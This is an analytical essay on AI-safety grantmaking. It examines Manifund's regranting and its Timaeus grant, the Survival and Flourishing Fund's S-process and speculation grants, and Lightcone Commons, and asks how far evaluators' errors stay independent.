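Richardson would have liked the Epoch grant better if several regrantors had contributed, because their agreement would be more evidence of quality. That preference is reasonable for a large grant that might do harm. Applying it to all grants would hurt the people regranting is supposed to help, since a good project that most evaluators underrate will usually have only one supporter.

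Hendrycks disputed the criticism of the AI Frontiers grant, saying that the publication was only weeks old and that an earlier grant of his would be a fairer example. The earlier grant, which he said had similar characteristics, provided $190,000 for a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge and is now one of Manifund's favourites. The two grants may differ more in how long they have had to succeed than in how well the regranting process worked.

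Any list of favourites also leaves out most of the grants. Manifund asked Claude to rank its regrants in hindsight and featured six of the top eight. If 3% of young AI safety projects did this well whoever chose them, a programme that supported 201 projects would have about six such successes even if its regrantors had no skill. Nobody knows the true rate, but funding for the field has grown so quickly that many groups from 2023 should have raised much more since. A fairer test would track every regrant and the projects that the same regrantors considered and turned down.

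### What the Timaeus grant shows

Manifund's most prominent success is Timaeus, a research group that began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how abrupt changes during training produce structure inside a model. In August 2023, four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland's team $143,200. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave the most, and Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd also contributed.

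Manifund (2026) reports that SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 that autumn (Richardson says $500,000), and that both SFF and Manifund's regrantors gave more in 2024. It also reports that Coefficient granted Timaeus $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient.

Manifund calculates what the first grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. That would make the regrantors' stake worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date.

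The conclusion depends heavily on giving Timaeus 20% of the credit for Resolution. The share could be higher, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but if it is below about 14%, this one grant no longer repays the whole programme. The calculation also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' stakes when a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the regrantors' stake would be worth about $3.9 million.

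Even a correct return wouldn't show that the regrantors found someone others would have missed, because Hoogland was already well connected in the field. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, which Kidd runs and Coefficient has funded. Hubinger therefore knew things about Hoogland that a stranger reading the application would not, which is an advantage of regranting.

SFF also approved Timaeus within a few months, so the regrantors didn't fund a good project that SFF had rejected. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later money anyway. Hoogland says the regrant let the team start months earlier, and is "pretty sure" it helped secure grants from SFF and others, who could see publicly who had backed the work. If it did, SFF's approval wasn't fully independent of the regrantors'.

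So the regrant mostly got the team its money sooner, with some chance that it saved the project. If there was a one-in-ten chance that nobody else would have funded the team, the regrant should be credited with about $0.76 million of Manifund's $7.6 million, plus the value of the earlier start. Manifund thinks a few months could matter a lot, because in one scenario the leading AI company has only a three-month lead when it fully automates its research. But that would make the 2023 grant important only if the early start left the research further ahead years later, which is hard to establish.

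Judging a grant by what another funder gives later is circular. Coefficient spent its $160 million in the hope of good research, so the spending shows only that Coefficient came to agree with the regrantors. Suppose one regrantor funds ten good projects that Coefficient will come to like, and another funds ten good projects in a blind spot that all the large funders share. Measured by later grants, the first regrantor has ten successes and the second has none, although only the second funded projects that nobody else would have.

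This could also change how regrantors behave. Manifund wants to give larger budgets to regrantors who have made good grants. If "good" means that Coefficient later funded the grantee, budgets will move towards regrantors who predict Coefficient well. Research results would be a better measure. Richardson notes that Timaeus has published many papers and believes that its central idea has held up, but admits to being poorly placed to judge the research agenda.

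### The S-process with two evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a system called the S-process to combine its evaluators' opinions without requiring them to agree. According to SFF, the software goes through the evaluators in turn, allocating the next portion of each one's money to the project where that evaluator thinks another dollar would be most valuable.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100,000 to direct, in steps of $10,000. The value each places on giving a project more money depends on how much it has already received from both of them.

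| Project | Ana's value per extra dollar | Ben's value per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability lab | 9 up to $60,000, then 6 up to $100,000, then 1 | 8 up to $60,000, then 2 |
| Theorist | 4 up to $50,000 | 0 |
| Summer school | 0 | 5 up to $100,000 |

Ana and Ben both start with the lab. After three turns, each has given it $30,000, for a total of $60,000. Ben now values another dollar for the lab at only 2, so he gives his remaining $70,000 to the summer school. Ana still values another dollar for the lab at 6 and gives it the next $40,000 alone. She gives her last $30,000 to the theorist.

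The lab receives $100,000, the summer school $70,000 and the theorist $30,000. A committee that required both approvals would have funded only the lab. If the software had averaged the two evaluators' values, the lab and the summer school would each have received $100,000 and the theorist nothing.

The S-process is therefore close to a polyarchy, but an evaluator who is alone in liking an applicant can give only as much as their own budget allows. Ana could afford the theorist only because Ben paid for part of the lab. Ben could cheat by pretending to see no value in the lab. Ana would then spend her whole $100,000 on it, the summer school would get all of Ben's money, and the theorist would get nothing. Mowshowitz says that evaluators can game the process to some extent, but not without making it obvious.

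Ana's and Ben's errors are independent only if they form their opinions independently. SFF's evaluators discuss the applications and can change the values they assign before the software makes the final calculation. If Ben wrongly persuades Ana that the theorist is hopeless, both of them will enter values into the S-process that reflect the same error.

### SFF's tracks and speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to widen the range of opinions by running several tracks. For 2026, it planned a main track with six evaluators and $10 million to $20 million, plus a freedom track and a fairness track, each with three evaluators and $2 million to $4 million. The freedom track deals with issues such as free speech and self-government, and the fairness track with monopolies and discrimination.

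Applicants can flag a proposal for one of the smaller tracks, but evaluators on all three tracks can support any eligible application. In 2025, evaluators supported applications outside their own track so often that the Survival and Flourishing Fund described the distinctions between tracks as less meaningful. This probably helps alignment researchers, who can get support from an evaluator on the freedom track after failing to persuade anyone on the main track. The tracks therefore work more like one panel of twelve people chosen for different reasons than like three separate funders.

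The fund's newer theme rounds, which cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, are more separate because each has its own evaluators with relevant experience. But a proposal can go through only one round, so these evaluators can't give a second chance to an applicant the main round rejected that year.

An application normally needs a speculation grant before it reaches any of these evaluators. Individuals called speculators make these grants throughout the year, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Approval also guarantees that the application can enter the next round. Over 95% of the applications that SFF's evaluators assessed in past rounds had received a speculation grant. An evaluator can add an application without one, but this rarely happens.

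Speculation grants get money to applicants quickly, but they also add a stage that applicants must pass before they can receive larger sums. The effect depends on how many speculators consider each application. Suppose two speculators and then two evaluators judge each project independently, and one approval is enough to pass each stage. In the running example, 71% of good projects and 13% of bad ones pass both stages. The value per applicant is 0.602, which is higher than the 0.552 from two separate funders.

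If only one speculator reads the application, 50% of good projects and 7% of bad ones get through, and the value falls to 0.446. That speculator rejects 40% of the good applicants before any evaluator has seen them, so adding evaluators to the later round wouldn't help them.

Even with this filter, the main round had more than 200 applications in 2026. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody could keep track of so many at once and that the process was "clearly breaking down". He has consistently spent longer than the suggested 30 hours, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. The rules required evaluators to return to every application more than once, which took many hours and produced little insight.

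SFF had planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million across the three tracks but ended up with $63 million. If all twelve planned evaluators took part, each directed an average of $5.25 million, or $175,000 per hour of the suggested time.

Evaluators under time pressure are likely to rely on what they already know. Mowshowitz had assessed many of the applicants before, which saved time. Relying on earlier assessments could also carry an old mistake into a new round, even when the applicant has improved. The panel may not have time to learn why a newcomer's work is unusual.

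### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process that works with any number of donors. Donors can choose projects themselves, follow one or more evaluators, or do both. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round.

The arrangement is partly an answer to what Manifund calls "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes the same problem, in which donors want to go last so that they have more left for the causes only they care about. A fair split gives funders less reason to wait.

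Applicants also need only one form. Besides the Long-Term Future Fund's applications, the platform has imported some from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and evaluators can recommend people who haven't applied. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applications to that fund, which the organisation Ought sponsors, also enter the platform's ordinary round. Sharing applications should save researchers from writing the same proposal several times and let them reach donors they have never heard of.

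A single form creates a new common source of error, much as reused game results did at pymetrics. If an applicant explains an idea badly, every evaluator on the platform reads the same poor explanation. Applicants can edit their proposals after submitting them, so they can at least correct a misunderstanding once they learn of it.

Lightcone Commons dropped several of SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to get equal consideration, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. Mowshowitz plans to skip most projects outside his main interests. Skipping applications gives evaluators more time for the subjects they understand, but fewer people will judge any one application.

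If seven evaluators each read a random third of the applications in the running example, 79% of good projects and 38% of bad ones get at least one approval. If all seven read every application, those figures rise to 99.8% of good projects and 79% of bad ones. The value per applicant is higher in this case when evaluators read less (0.484 compared with 0.366), because seven people with fixed standards approve too many bad projects when they all read everything.

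But evaluators don't choose what to read at random. If six of the seven skip a proposal in pure mathematics because they don't understand it, its author depends on the seventh. If that one skips it too, the author will get no money, though nobody has judged the idea to be bad. The platform could list the applications that no evaluator has opened and ask an outsider to read them.

Evaluators who read a project can learn what the others think, because by default they and the donors can see one another's priorities, and the platform hosts their debates. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, donors and evaluators can see each application by default and may show it to outside references. This openness makes it easier to catch a false claim or a weak argument, but also easier for a respected evaluator to influence everyone else before they have formed their own opinions. Since nobody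 can veto a grant, an evaluator who isn't persuaded by others' objections can still support the project.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, so recommending $1 million in grants pays $20,000. Evaluators who want a larger budget have to win donors' trust. This rewards clear explanations and good judgment, but it might also favour people whose opinions donors already find sensible.

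The platform also offers faster funding through direct grantors, whom donors appoint to make small grants alone under whatever level of review the donor wants. If the project later wins money in a round, that money first repays the direct grantor's budget. A commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus suggested a similar system, in which a large funder would repay a smaller one that had already funded the same project. The commenter argued that small funders would then rush to support projects they expected Coefficient to like, instead of leaving those projects to Coefficient.

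Repaying grantors when evaluators later support their choices would get money to popular projects sooner, but it wouldn't encourage independent judgment. Suppose two grantors each start with $100,000, spend everything they have before each quarterly round, and get back only what the round repays. The evaluators later support the first grantor's choices 80% of the time and the second's 20% of the time. Over four rounds, the first can give away about $295,000 and the second about $125,000. If the second grantor is finding good projects that the evaluators underrate, this system leaves less money with the grantor who would use it better. Donors can correct this by topping up the budgets of grantors whose choices they admire.

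Mowshowitz expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, and the platform has now decided its grants. Measuring how often the evaluators made the same mistakes would take more than a list of those grants. It would require each evaluator's opinions from before they read the others', including opinions of projects that received no funding.

### Which errors stay independent

| Design | Who can approve alone | What evaluators see of others' views | Who picks them | Errors likeliest to stay independent |
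|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | A regrantor, subject to Manifund's approval | Earlier grants and public comments | Manifund and some donors | Personal taste and private information |
| SFF | A speculator for early money; an evaluator for a share of the round | Discussion before the final values | SFF's organisers | Strong opinions that survive discussion |
| Lightcone Commons | A donor, an evaluator with donors' backing or a direct grantor | Most priorities and written evaluations | Oliver Habryka and participating donors | Those of evaluators from outside Habryka's network |

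The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme was most like Manifund's, with staff choosing the regrantors and keeping a final check on grants. In both programmes, a single regrantor with an unusual opinion could get a project funded. Neither protected applicants from mistakes in choosing the regrantors.

Regranting can also avoid errors caused by institutional limits. Manifund would like to recruit grantmakers from Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic, who sometimes find projects that are too small or strange for their employers to fund. A regranting budget would let them fund these projects, but it wouldn't change their minds about projects they had already judged to be bad.

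Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few excellent opportunities. This is plausible if they know of different opportunities. Manifund has listed 34 people it would like as regrantors in 2026, though not all have agreed. Six of them work at Anthropic. Manifund lists one person in the category for people who would bring in different networks, a student on leave who works at Constellation, a centre for AI safety research. It acknowledges that it needs more people in this category.

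Suppose each of the 34 regrantors knows 2% of the good researchers who need money. If their networks are independent, together they will know about 50% of these researchers, and another 34 regrantors would raise the figure to 75%. If instead all their contacts come from the same well-connected fifth of the field, together they will know only 19%, and another 34 from the same circles would add about half a percentage point. One new regrantor who knew 2% of the researchers, all outside those circles, would add two percentage points.
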